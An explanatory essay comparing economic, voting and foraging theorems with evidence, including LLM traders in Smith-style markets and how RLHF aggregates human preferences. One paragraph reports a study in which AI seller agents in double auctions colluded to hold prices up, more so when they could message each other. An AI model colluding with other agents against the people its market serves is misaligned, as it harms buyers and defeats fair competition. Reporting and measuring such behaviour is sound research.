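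Real traders do more than bid at random, though. Random programs start each round with the same wide scatter of prices, while Smith's students traded closer to $2.00 with practice. In the MobLab data, prices within a round moved much as they would with random traders. A rise tended to precede a fall, with a correlation of −0.46 between successive changes. Random traders would give about −0.5, while two theories of more sophisticated traders predict zero or a positive number. But the range of prices narrowed between rounds, which requires some learning.

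### The same market with AI traders

In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) gave Smith's cards to AI agents based on large language models. All 22 traders in a market used the same model. The researchers told the agents to maximize profit, showed them the history of bids and trades, and ran each market ten times. The table compares the fifth and final round with Smith's.

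| Traders | Trades (theory: 6) | Average price (theory: $2.00) | Typical distance from $2.00 | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's students | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |

None of the models fully reached equilibrium, and the smallest came closest. The main cause seems to be that the agents haggled too long. They usually improved on the best bid or offer by one cent, and GPT-5.4 rarely traded until the gap between the two had almost closed. Because a round had at most 300 turns, or about 14 per agent, many agents ran out of turns before making a profitable trade. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that more turns might have produced more trades.

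Smith's single class is also a demanding standard. The MobLab students, playing mostly their first or second round, made 81.5% of the possible gains. In their own first round, Gemini 3.1 Pro made 83% and GPT-5.4 mini 79%, though GPT-5.4 made only 47%. The clearer difference from humans is that the two larger models didn't steadily improve with repetition. The experiment used models from early 2026 and wasn't designed to isolate the effect of size, so it can't establish whether more capable agents make worse markets.

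AI traders can also fail to reach equilibrium because they cooperate with each other. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), five sellers and five buyers, all AI agents, traded for 30 rounds. The sellers colluded significantly more when they could send each other messages. Struski and colleagues warn that high prices alone don't prove collusion, because AI agents may fail to reach the competitive price even without colluding. But comparing the same kind of sellers with and without messages largely avoids that problem.

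### Penalty kicks

Professional sport is a good place to look for people who meet a theorem's premises. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem covers two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It shows that if each player has a finite number of options and may choose among them at random, there is an average payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can prevent them from exceeding.

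Imagine a penalty kick with these chances of scoring, with left and right as the kicker sees them:

| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kick left | 60% | 90% |
| Kick right | 95% | 70% |

A keeper can anticipate a kicker who always chooses the same side. Suppose the kicker instead kicks left with probability p. If the keeper dives left, the kicker scores with probability 0.60p + 0.95(1 − p) = 0.95 − 0.35p. If the keeper dives right, the kicker scores with probability 0.90p + 0.70(1 − p) = 0.70 + 0.20p. These are equal when p = 5/11, so the kicker then scores about 79% of the time whichever way the keeper dives. By the same method, a keeper who dives left with probability 4/11 limits any kicker to scoring about 79% of the time.

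The theorem can predict changes in a surprising direction. If the kicker practices until he always scores when he kicks right and the keeper dives left, he should kick right less often, 50% of the time instead of 55%, because the keeper will now guard that side more.

Researchers don't know the scoring chances for any real pair of kicker and keeper, so they can't calculate how often each player should choose each side. They can still test two of the theory's predictions. A kicker should score equally often on both sides, because otherwise the keeper should guard the better side more. And each choice should be independent of the last, because an opponent can exploit a pattern.

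In a 2003 study of 1,417 penalties, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta found a statistically significant difference in scoring rate between sides for only two of 22 kickers, when about one would be expected by chance. Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose studied 459 kicks in the French and Italian leagues and confirmed some broader predictions, including that kickers choose the center more often than keepers do. These results fit the theory, but the test for individual kickers is weak. A kicker who scores 13 out of 15 on one side and 11 out of 15 on the other might really be worse on the second side or might just have been unlucky.

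### Half a million serves

Tennis gives researchers many more observations of the same two opponents. In 2001, Mark Walker and John Wooders examined about 3,000 serves from ten men's matches. Servers won about equally often whether they aimed left or right, as the theorem predicts, but they switched sides too often for their choices to be random.

Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, repeated the test with 465,262 serves recorded by a ball-tracking system in more than 3,000 matches. On first serves from the right-hand side of the court, men won 65.0% of points when they served left and 64.7% when they served right. For women the figures were 57.9% and 56.6%. The researchers also compared the two directions within each match and found no sign that men's win rates differed. The results for women were less clear. The receiver has to equalize the server's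 chances by guarding the two sides in the right proportions, and higher-ranked women did this but lower-ranked women did not.

Both men and women still switched serve direction too often. A man who serves right half the time overall does so only 42% of the time after a serve to the right, and a woman only 34%. Higher-ranked men switched less often, but rank made no difference among women. Gauriot and colleagues suspect that competition weeds out predictable men, because the serve matters more in the men's game.

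Even so, the professionals came far closer to the theory than people in a laboratory did. When Gauriot and colleagues applied their test to a 1987 experiment with a simple card game, it clearly rejected equal win rates after only 5,250 choices. Skill on the field may not carry over to such games. A 2008 experiment seemed to show that professional footballers play them as the theorem predicts, but other researchers failed to replicate it, and Wooders argued that even the original data didn't fit the theory.

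Theory's good record in tennis is now disputed too. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) added serves aimed at the receiver's body and analyzed whole service games instead of single points. It also allowed for "muscle memory," the possibility that a player serves or returns better after repeating a shot. If repetition affects success, some dependence between serves is consistent with equilibrium, but at any given score every serve direction should still give the same chance of winning. For most of the elite players studied, the chance of winning differed by direction.

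These findings are compatible with those of Gauriot and colleagues, because a server might win 65% of points in each direction overall but do better on the left at one score and on the right at another. Small errors of this kind add up over a service game. Raising the chance of winning each point from 50% to 55% raises the chance of winning the game from 50% to 62%.

Anderson and colleagues estimate that Rafael Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by choosing his serves optimally. That estimate holds only if Djokovic doesn't notice and adapt, so Nadal probably couldn't have gained that much in practice. The evidence that win rates are unequal doesn't depend on this estimate.

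The evidence from other sports is mixed. Anderson and colleagues cite studies in which baseball pitchers got significantly different results from different types of pitch, and American football teams made poor decisions on fourth down. Experience and money seem to bring people closer to the minimax prediction, but people don't always reach it.

### Trades that shouldn't happen

In Smith's market, the cards gave people a reason to trade, and nobody could buy a unit to resell it later. Many financial assets are different, because they will pay the same amount to whoever owns them. Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem applies to such assets.

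Suppose neither Anna nor Ben wanted to trade yesterday, but today Ben hears some news and offers Anna $50 for a share. Anna should wonder what Ben knows, and if she accepts, Ben should wonder what she knows. Any profit for Ben is a loss for Anna. If both willingly accept, and this is common knowledge, then each must expect to gain on average in the situations where they both accept. Anna must therefore expect Ben to lose on average in those situations, while Ben expects to gain. But if they started with the same beliefs about what might happen, they must agree on Ben's average gain, so they don't trade.

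The Bank for International Settlements put currency trading at about $9.6 trillion a day in April 2025, so four days of it exceed a year of world trade in goods and services. Not all of this contradicts the theorem, which allows people to trade because they need cash or want to reduce a risk. But in Brad Barber and Terrance Odean's study of 66,465 American households, those that traded most earned 11.4% a year between 1991 and 1996 while the market returned 17.9%, and trading costs caused most of the gap. People who were only raising cash or reducing risk would have had little reason to pay so much to trade.

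The theorem is a very poor predictor of how much people trade on news, perhaps because investors start with different beliefs or think they are smarter than the people they trade with.

### Deals that fall through

Sometimes the puzzle is that people trade too little. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary bargaining procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee a deal whenever the buyer values an item more than the seller does. The theorem assumes that each side knows only its own value for the item, that the possible values overlap, and that both sides act in their own interest.

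Suppose a buyer and a seller each value a used car at somewhere between $5,000 and $6,000, with every amount equally likely. The buyer can gain by pretending to value the car less, and the seller by pretending to value it more. A procedure that completes every worthwhile deal and gives the buyer no reason to lie must let the buyer keep the whole gain from the trade on average. The same is true of the seller, so together they need twice as much as the trade produces. The best procedure without a subsidy completes a deal only when the buyer's value is at least $250 higher than the seller's. It misses 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these are the least valuable ones, so it loses only about 16% of the possible gains.

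Bradley Larsen (2020) compared this limit with real bargaining in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, using about 265,000 negotiations from American wholesale used-car auctions. If the bidding ends below a seller's secret minimum price, the seller and the highest bidder can negotiate. Larsen estimated buyers' values from the auction bids, and set upper and lower bounds on sellers' values from their responses to the first offer.

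About 35% of the negotiations failed, and in more than half of those the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. The loss that the theorem shows to be unavoidable explains little of the lost value. Even under the best possible procedure, private information would cost $9 to $59 per negotiation. Real bargaining lost another $377 to $1,123 for cars sold by dealers, and $223 to $834 for cars sold by large companies such as rental firms. Even with the highest estimate of the unavoidable loss and the lowest estimate of the rest, the theorem accounts for about a fifth of the total, and the true share is probably much smaller.

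It may account for more of the lost deals. The best procedure would still miss worthwhile deals in 3 to 16% of negotiations, compared with 17 to 24% in reality. Most of the deals it misses offer little gain, as in the $5,000 to $6,000 example.

The theorem correctly predicted that some good deals would fail, but it leaves most of the problem in this market unexplained. Larsen suggests that back-and-forth haggling may be inefficient, or that buyers and sellers may have settled into bad habits. Part of the gap may be impossible to close, because the best procedure requires everyone to know how buyers' and sellers' values are distributed and could be too complicated for real traders to follow.

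## Did Arrow's theorem foretell unstable and arbitrary elections?

Elections, like markets, turn many individual choices into one result. The best-known theorem about elections is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, published in 1951. Political scientists later used it to argue that election results are unstable and largely arbitrary.

### What Arrow proved

Suppose a group of voters each rank at least three candidates, and a voting rule combines their rankings into one ranking for the group, with ties allowed. Arrow asked for a rule that meets five conditions:

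- *Any preferences:* the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Consistency:* the group ranking is complete and transitive, like an individual's preferences in expected utility theory, so it can't run in a circle.
- *Unanimity:* if every voter prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* how the group ranks A against B depends only on how each voter ranks A against B. Their opinions of C make no difference. (This is unrelated to the independence axiom for lotteries.)
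- *No dictator:* no voter's preferences always become the group's, whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions. The Borda count, for example, breaks the independence condition. With three candidates, it gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) describes an electorate in which 60% of voters rank the candidates A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. For every 100 voters, A gets 120 points and B gets 140, so B wins. But if C drops out, A beats B by 60 votes to 40. C is a spoiler, a losing candidate whose presence changes who wins.

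Deciding each pair of candidates by majority vote avoids this problem but can break the consistency condition. Suppose three voters have these preferences:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Carla | C | A | B |

Anna and Carla prefer A to B, Anna and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Carla prefer C to A. This is a majority cycle, also called Condorcet's paradox after the French mathematician who described it in 1785.

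A cycle makes spoilers hard to avoid. Suppose a rule follows the majority whenever only two candidates are running. If it elects A in this example and B then drops out, C wins. Electing B or C instead leads to the same problem. Arrow's theorem shows that abandoning majority rule doesn't help unless we give up one of the other conditions.

A Condorcet winner is a candidate who would beat every other in a two-way vote. If there is one and the rule elects that candidate, any of the losers can drop out without changing the result. Arrow's theorem shows only that trouble occurs for at least one combination of preferences. To find out how often voters face trouble that no majority-based rule can avoid, we need to know how often there is no Condorcet winner.

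### Agendas and tactical votes

In 1976 Richard McKelvey proved a result that made cycles seem a more serious problem. Suppose policies are points on a map with at least two dimensions, such as the tax rate and the defense budget, and each voter prefers points closer to their own favorite. Unless some point can beat or tie every other in a majority vote, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. Barbaro and Kurella note that such a point generally exists only if voters' favorites are arranged symmetrically around it, which is very unlikely in a large electorate.

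Whoever decides the order of votes could therefore get almost any result. A simpler setting shows how. Anna, Ben and Carla have $100 to divide, each cares only about their own share, and Carla chooses what they vote on:

| Proposal | Anna | Ben | Carla | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $34 | $33 | $33 | |
| First vote | $50 | $50 | $0 | Anna, Ben |
| Second vote | $51 | $0 | $49 | Anna, Carla |
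| Third vote | $0 | $1 | $99 | Ben, Carla |

Carla ends up with $99 after three majority votes. But the plan works only if nobody looks ahead. If Anna foresaw the third vote, she would turn down the extra dollar in the second.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved in the 1970s that tactical voting can't be ruled out either. Their theorem covers rules that pick a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance, and that allow at least three candidates to win. Under any such rule, either one voter is a dictator or there is some situation where a voter can get a better result by submitting a false ranking. Again, the theorem doesn't show how common those situations are.

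### Riker's forecast and Mackie's reply

The political scientist William Riker applied these theorems to real democracies in his 1982 book *Liberalism Against Populism*. He pointed out that reasonable voting rules can choose different winners from the same preferences. He also argued that cycles may exist unnoticed, and that politicians can exploit them by controlling the agenda or raising new issues. Since people may also vote tactically, he concluded that we can't infer what the public wanted from an election result. Riker still valued elections, but mainly because they let voters remove bad leaders.

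The year before, in "Why So Much Stability?", Gordon Tullock had pointed out that if majorities can overturn any decision, legislatures should keep reversing themselves, but they mostly don't. He argued that legislators prevent this by trading votes. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast instead credited legislative rules, such as those that let committees decide which proposals reach a vote. Under both explanations, cycles could be common without causing chaos.

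Cycles may also be rare. Riker's evidence for them came largely from historical cases, and in *Democracy Defended* (2003) Gerry Mackie re-examined these and concluded that almost none involved a real cycle. One case concerned a 1956 bill in the US House of Representatives to pay for school construction. Members voted to add an amendment by Adam Clayton Powell that denied money to segregated schools, and then rejected the amended bill. According to Riker, a majority would have passed the original bill. Majorities would then have preferred the amended bill to the original, no bill to the amended bill, and the original to no bill, which is a cycle. But the House didn't vote on whether to pass the original bill, and Mackie argued that it would probably have failed too.

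Riker estimated how voters in 1860 would have ranked the four main presidential candidates and found a cycle involving Abraham Lincoln, Stephen Douglas and John Bell. Mackie instead estimated that Douglas was the Condorcet winner. Disputes like this are hard to settle because the voters left no record of their full rankings. Ranked ballots and large surveys now provide much better evidence.

### How often majorities cycle

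To predict how often cycles occur, theorists must assume something about which preferences people have. The simplest assumption is that each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking. Three voters can then rank three candidates in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these (5.6%) produce a cycle. For very large electorates, *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) reports that there is no Condorcet winner 8.8% of the time with three candidates, 17.6% with four, 25.1% with five and 48.9% with ten.

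Early evidence seemed to support this. *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle* (Song, 2021) cites Adrian Van Deemen's 2014 survey of research on 265 elections. The studies had found cycles in 25, about 9%. But researchers are more likely to write about an election if it contains a paradox, and the survey mixed public elections with votes in legislatures and private organizations. Van Deemen considered the question unsettled.

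Complete collections of ballots give different results. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, checked four of them for Condorcet winners. The table compares their counts with predictions based on Harrison-Trainor's figures for the average number of options. These predictions are rough because the number of options varies and some electorates are small.

| Contests | Number | Average options | No Condorcet winner: predicted | No Condorcet winner: actual |
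|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 5 | 25% | 0.4% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 7 | 37% | 1.3% |
| Australian elections | 328 | 6 | 32% | 0% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 9 | 45% | 26% |

(Todd and Volić write that their new voting method found the Condorcet winner in all of "more than 20,000" elections. By their own counts, only 18,345 of the elections had one.)

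The American figure includes some elections in which a majority ranked one candidate first, which automatically makes that candidate the Condorcet winner. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023) excluded those elections in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, and 181 of the remaining 182 still had a Condorcet winner.

Cycles do occur in real elections. When the ranked ballots from a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, are used to compare candidates two at a time, Mike Hutchinson beats Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beats Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beats Hutchinson by 46. Hutchinson won the seat, although more voters ranked Manigo above him than below him.

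Most countries don't use ranked ballots, so Barbaro and Kurella used surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries. Respondents had rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, which shows whom they would support in any two-way contest. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle that prevented a Condorcet winner. Of the 41 presidential elections, only Peru's in 2011 had one, and it disappeared when the researchers corrected for groups the survey had underrepresented. They found five cycles among all 8,099 possible sets of three parties or candidates. Song found a similarly low rate in German surveys, with 206 cycles among 181,579 sets of three politicians.

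The surveys are limited because they treat each country as a single district and because Barbaro and Kurella assumed that people dislike any party they didn't rate. But filling in the missing ratings with typical values made no meaningful difference to how often cycles appeared. For large public elections, the equal-likelihood assumption is wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### Why cycles are rare

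The most likely explanation is that voters largely agree on which candidates are on the left and which are on the right, even though they disagree about who is best. Preferences are called single-peaked if each voter has a favorite and likes the other candidates less the further they are from that favorite in either direction. Single-peaked preferences guarantee a Condorcet winner if the number of voters is odd, as *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) notes.

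This is because, when voters are lined up from left to right by their favorites, the middle voter's favorite beats any candidate further to the right. She and everyone to her left prefer it, and together they are a majority. The same argument works for candidates further to the left.

Arrow's proof doesn't apply to an electorate like this, because the voting rule no longer has to work for every combination of preferences. But real electorates never fit the pattern perfectly, since among thousands of voters some will rank the far left first and the far right second.

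The pattern only has to hold roughly. Suppose Left beats Center, Center beats Right, and Right beats Left. More than half of voters prefer Left to Center, and more than half prefer Right to Left. These two majorities add up to over 100%, so the people who belong to both must outnumber those who belong to neither. Voters in both majorities rank the candidates Right, Left, Center, while those in neither have the opposite ranking of Center, Left, Right. This cycle therefore requires right-wing voters who put the centrist last to outnumber centrists who lean left, which would be strange in most countries. A cycle in the other direction requires the same with left and right swapped.

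The Dutch election of 2017 was the closest contest in Barbaro and Kurella's data. Among 938 respondents, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by only 15 respondents, and the VVD beat the left-wing GroenLinks by only 8. A cycle was still very unlikely, because just 50 respondents ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last.

In 83% of the elections, Barbaro and Kurella needed two or three dimensions to account for people's ratings. McKelvey's theorem covers politics with more than one dimension, but it allows votes on every conceivable policy, while an election offers only a few candidates. Voters may also be spread fairly evenly around a center, in which case candidates closer to the center tend to beat those further out. In a standard model that Song describes, voters' ideal positions follow a bell curve in every dimension, and the chance of a cycle falls to zero as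 the electorate grows.

When there is no shared ordering, cycles and ties become much more common. Boehmer and Schaar (2023), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, treated sports results, music charts and other rankings as elections, and drew samples with 30 votes and 15 options. Overall, 86% of the samples had a Condorcet winner. For a ranking of cities, only 37% did, and in another 28% some city at least tied with every rival. The "voters" there were 12 measures of quality of life, and there is no reason to expect different measures to line up cities along one scale. The online polls probably have a similar problem, since they cover all sorts of topics. They are also small (those with a Condorcet winner average 33 ballots), so ties may explain why some polls have no Condorcet winner.

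Legislatures are closer to McKelvey's setting than elections are, because members can amend a bill in countless ways. Harrison-Trainor cites reports of cycles in the US House and in the Swedish and Norwegian parliaments. Control over the agenda can also affect real decisions. In 1977 Michael Levine and Charles Plott described how they had steered a flying club toward the planes they wanted by designing the order of votes. But when Plott and Morris Fiorina had small committees choose points on a two-dimensional map, the results stayed clustered even when no point was a Condorcet winner. McKelvey's theorem shows that a committee could end up anywhere but does not predict that it will wander.

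### Same voters, different winners

Riker's claim that the result depends on the voting rule has held up better than his claim about cycles. In the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, three reasonable rules would have chosen three different people. Kurt Wright had the most first-choice votes. Andy Montroll was the Condorcet winner. Bob Kiss won because the city used instant-runoff voting, the usual form of ranked-choice voting in the United States. This method eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-choice votes, transfers those ballots to the voters' next choices, and repeats until someone has a majority of the remaining ballots.

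Burlington is an unusual case for instant-runoff voting, but other systems pass over the Condorcet winner fairly often. Barbaro and Kurella found that the Condorcet winner became the largest party in only 61% of parliamentary elections with proportional representation. In the Netherlands in 2010, for example, D66 was the Condorcet winner but got 7% of the vote. Condorcet winners still joined the government after about 90% of these elections. The Borda count would have chosen the Condorcet winner in 93% of all the elections in the study.

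So the choice of rule matters, but this doesn't make the results arbitrary in Riker's sense. If a majority prefers one candidate to each of the others, we can call it a mistake when a rule elects someone else. Boehmer and Schaar found that voting rules disagreed much more often when there was no Condorcet winner, a situation that is rare in large elections.

Graham-Squire and McCune also counted how often instant-runoff voting went wrong in their 182 American elections. It failed to elect an existing Condorcet winner in 1.1% of them. In 1.6%, removing one or more losers would have changed the winner. In 3.8%, a group of voters could have got a result they preferred by insincerely ranking a compromise candidate first. These rates could be slightly too low, because the researchers couldn't check every possibility in elections with many candidates.

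The most common problem, which had little to do with Arrow's theorem, was that candidates won with fewer than half of all ballots cast. This happened in 95 of the elections, because many voters hadn't ranked either finalist. It was more common where the rules limited how many candidates people could rank.

Alaska's special election for Congress in August 2022 was an unusually good test of tactical voting. The Democrat Mary Peltola beat the Republican Sarah Palin in the final round by 91,277 votes to 86,044. Another Republican, Nick Begich, would have beaten either of them one on one, but he had the fewest first-choice votes and was eliminated. If about 5,400 of the people who ranked Palin first and Begich second had put Begich first, he would have won instead of Peltola, their last choice.

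These voters got another chance three months later, when the same three candidates ran again, along with a minor fourth one. Few seem to have changed how they voted. Palin again finished ahead of Begich, and Peltola won, this time as the Condorcet winner. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem correctly implies that opportunities for tactical voting exist, but this electorate mostly ignored a fairly obvious one. Voters may be more tactical under plurality voting, where not wasting a vote is a familiar idea and easy to apply.

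How rare paradoxes are also depends on which ones we count. In *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, McCune and Wilson (2025) studied cases in which the ballots can be divided into two groups so that a candidate who loses the full election wins in both. They concluded that three-candidate instant-runoff elections are highly susceptible to this paradox. But they counted any division of the ballots, however contrived, so many of these cases wouldn't bother a real voter. In *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, McCune and Wilson (2026) found that instant-runoff voting seldom elects the weakest of three candidates. The chance was mostly below 5%, although it rose above 20% in some simulations of extremely polarized electorates.

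### Pooling human feedback to train AI

AI developers also have to combine the preferences of people who disagree. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from an AI system. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict these comparisons by scoring each answer, and the developer trains the system to produce high-scoring answers. In 2023 Abhilash Mishra used Arrow's theorem and related results to argue that no single voting procedure can align AI systems with everyone's preferences through RLHF.

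Any method of pooling rankings must break at least one of Arrow's conditions, as every voting rule does, yet elections still work. In a 2024 paper, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued that social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, can help AI developers choose whom to ask for feedback and how to combine it. Developers can also ask people to rate answers instead of just ranking them. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply if the rating scale means the same thing to everyone, although it is hard to know whether it does.

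Standard RLHF breaks Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options shouldn't depend on a third. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that when people disagree, it tends to rank answers as the Borda count would. Suppose A, B and C in the 60–40 example are answers to a question, and people compare all three pairs equally often. A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, so B gets the higher score even though 60% of people prefer A. If C were removed from the training data, A would get the higher score. Luise Ge and colleagues found in 2024 that, with a common kind of reward model, standard methods can rank one answer above another even though everybody prefers the second. They also designed a method that avoids this.

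How much cycles matter for AI depends on how often they occur in people's feedback. Kaizhao Liu and colleagues proved in 2025 that a reward model can't represent the majority's preferences if they contain a cycle. They also proved that, if preferences are random in a certain way, a cycle somewhere among the answers becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. We should be skeptical of that forecast, because assuming random preferences led to large overestimates of how often cycles occur among political candidates. But AI answers may have more in common with the online polls than with elections, because there are a huge number of possible answers and people judging poems have no equivalent of the left-right political spectrum.

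Recent research on "distortion" measures how much worse off people can be because a method uses only which answers they prefer, and not by how much. Suppose 60 of 100 users rate answer A at 0.6 and answer B at 0.5, while the other 40 rate A at 0 and B at 1. A wins the vote, although its average rating is only 0.36 and B's is 0.70. The distortion is 0.70 ÷ 0.36, or about 1.9.

Inconsistent answers can help here. If people choose almost at random when they barely care, the 60 users will often pick B, while the other 40 will nearly always pick it, so B can win. In 2025 Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang analyzed this using a number, β, that is higher when people choose their preferred answer more reliably. They proved that the lowest worst-case distortion any method can achieve is about β/2 when β is large. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this by searching for a mix of answers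 that no alternative would beat in a majority of comparisons. For standard RLHF, the worst case is at least about β. It can grow exponentially with β, or have no upper limit, when developers keep the system close to its original behavior, as they usually do.

These are worst-case results, so they don't show how much real users lose. But they give developers a reason to choose one method over another, which Arrow's theorem alone can't do.

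## Do animals forage at the calculated optimum?

Natural selection gives biologists a reason to expect optimal behavior from animals, one that doesn't apply to voters or traders. Animals that feed efficiently tend to leave more offspring, so selection could bring their behavior close to the optimum without the animals calculating anything. Since 1966, biologists have used this idea, called optimal foraging theory, to predict what animals eat and when they leave one feeding spot for another.

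### When to leave a patch

Pyke (2019), in *Optimal Foraging Theory*, gives the example of a hummingbird drinking from a flower. The bird gets nectar quickly at first, then more slowly as the flower empties. At some point it should fly to a fresh flower, even though it gets no nectar on the way. Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem (1976) gives the best time to leave.

Suppose all patches of food are alike and it takes time T to travel from one to the next. An animal that stays in a patch for time t gains g(t) units of energy there. Its long-run rate of gain is

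R(t) = g(t) ÷ (t + T).

At the best t, a slightly longer stay would neither raise nor lower this rate, so the derivative of R is zero. That happens when

g′(t) = g(t) ÷ (t + T).

The left side is the animal's current rate of energy gain, and the right side is its average rate over travel and feeding together. The animal should leave a patch when its rate of gain there falls to the average for the habitat, because staying longer raises the average until that point and lowers it afterwards. If patches differ in quality, the animal should leave every kind at the same rate of gain, which usually means staying longer in the rich ones.

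For example, let g(t) = 100t/(t + 4), with time in seconds, and let the trip take 9 seconds. Then

R(t) = 100t ÷ [(t + 4)(t + 9)] = 100 ÷ (t + 36/t + 13).

This is highest when t equals 36/t, so the best stay is √(4 × 9) = 6 seconds. The animal gains 60 units every 15 seconds, or 4 per second. When it leaves, its rate of gain in the patch, 400/(6 + 4)², is also 4 per second.

For a travel time of T seconds, the best stay is √(4T) seconds. Increasing the trip from 9 seconds to 36 would therefore double the best stay from 6 seconds to 12. The theorem gives both a point prediction (a stay of 6 seconds) and a directional one (stays lengthen as trips do).

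### Why the exact answer is fragile

The animal in this example can miss the optimum by a lot without losing much food:

| Stay | Energy per second | Loss compared with the best stay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 3.57 | 11% |
| 4 seconds | 3.85 | 4% |
| 6 seconds | 4.00 | none |
| 9 seconds | 3.85 | 4% |
| 12 seconds | 3.57 | 11% |

An animal that stays 9 seconds instead of the optimal 6 stays 50% too long but gets only 4% less energy. Similarly, Minneapolis drivers often missed the quickest route but seldom lost more than a few minutes. Biologists call an optimum like this flat. A flat optimum makes exact predictions unreliable, because any small benefit of staying that the model leaves out, such as extra safety, could make 9 seconds better than 6. Natural selection also acts only weakly on such small differences.

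Leaving 3 seconds early reduces an animal's gain by 11%, compared with 4% for leaving 3 seconds late. An animal that can't time its departures precisely should therefore aim to leave a bit late. If it always misses its target by 3 seconds, early half the time and late the other half, it gains the most by aiming for about 7.4 seconds. A biologist who compared its average stay with the theorem's 6 seconds would conclude that it stays too long.

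### Which prey to take

The other classic model concerns prey that an animal meets one at a time. Suppose a bird eats big worms, which contain 10 units of energy and take 2 seconds to eat, and small ones, which contain 2 units and take 1 second. If it finds a big worm after every 2 seconds of searching, eating only big worms gives it 10 units every 4 seconds, or 2.5 per second. A small worm provides only 2 units per second of eating, so the bird should ignore it. If big worms become scarce and take 8 seconds to find, eating only big worms gives the bird 1 unit per second, so it should also eat every small worm it meets.

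The model has three main predictions. Animals should prefer the prey that yields the most energy per second of handling. They should either always take a given kind of prey or never take it, which is known as the zero-one rule. Whether they take small worms should depend on how common the big ones are, but not on how common the small ones are.

### Right direction, wrong numbers

The exact predictions of both models have mostly failed. Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, reports that he and John Krebs found only 11 unambiguous quantitative matches among the 125 studies they tabulated in 1986. About 64% of the studies weren't designed to test exact numbers, but even if all 11 matches came from the other 45 or so, only about a quarter of those would have succeeded. Stephens and Krebs also took each study's conclusions at face value, and critics have disputed some of the matches.

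Nonacs (2001) surveyed tests of the patch model in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*. In 23 of 26 studies the animals departed from the optimum, and in 19 of them they mostly stayed too long. Animals in seven further studies didn't fit the theorem either, but he couldn't determine whether they stayed too long or left too early. The errors varied widely in size. Bluegill sunfish stayed 4 to 157% longer than predicted, while horned lizards overstayed only slightly. In one experiment, 11 of 12 starlings matched the prediction.

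Animals consistently stay in food patches longer than the marginal value theorem predicts, and Nonacs concluded from this that the theorem leaves out something important. If animals missed the optimum only because small errors in timing barely reduce their food intake, we would expect them to leave too early about as often as too late.

The directional predictions did much better. In 1990 Stephens knew of only two exceptions to the rule that animals stay longer in a patch when the next one is further away. In one, travel time made no difference, and in the other it had an effect when the theory predicted none. Russell Gray, who considered foraging models a dismal failure, found the predicted preference for profitable prey in over 75% of relevant studies, but he dismissed this success as trivially obvious. Thomas Schoener replied that the preference hadn't been obvious to earlier ecologists,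 who mostly argued about whether animals were selective at all.

In *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* (2019), rats received a drink that started at 90 microliters and shrank by either 8 or 16 microliters each time they stayed. They left about 2.6 turns earlier when it shrank faster, as the theorem predicts. But in the same experiment, they stayed on average two turns longer than the theorem's optimum.

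The prey model's zero-one rule has consistently failed, because animals take some kinds of prey only part of the time. The prediction about abundance has had mixed results.

Andrew Sih and Bent Christensen concluded in a 2001 review that the model usually works for animals that eat immobile food, such as seeds, nectar or clams, but often fails for those that hunt moving prey. This makes sense, because a hunter's diet depends partly on which prey cross its path and which escape, while the model predicts only which prey the hunter will choose to attack.

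### Predictions that many models share

Stephens noticed that the successful predictions were the ones theorists had the most reason to trust before they were tested. John McNamara had argued in 1982 that any model in which animals maximize their rate of gain would predict longer stays after longer trips. The zero-one rule, by contrast, depends on one particular version of the model and no longer holds once a little random variation in choice is allowed. A bird that sometimes misjudges how common big worms are will eat some of the small worms it meets, even if it usually chooses well.

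The predictions that have held up are shared by many versions of the model, so we can't use them to tell which version is right. Predictions specific to one version have failed. Stephens gave up the view that animals maximize their long-run rate of energy intake and adopted a vaguer one, that they tend to prefer more food in less time.

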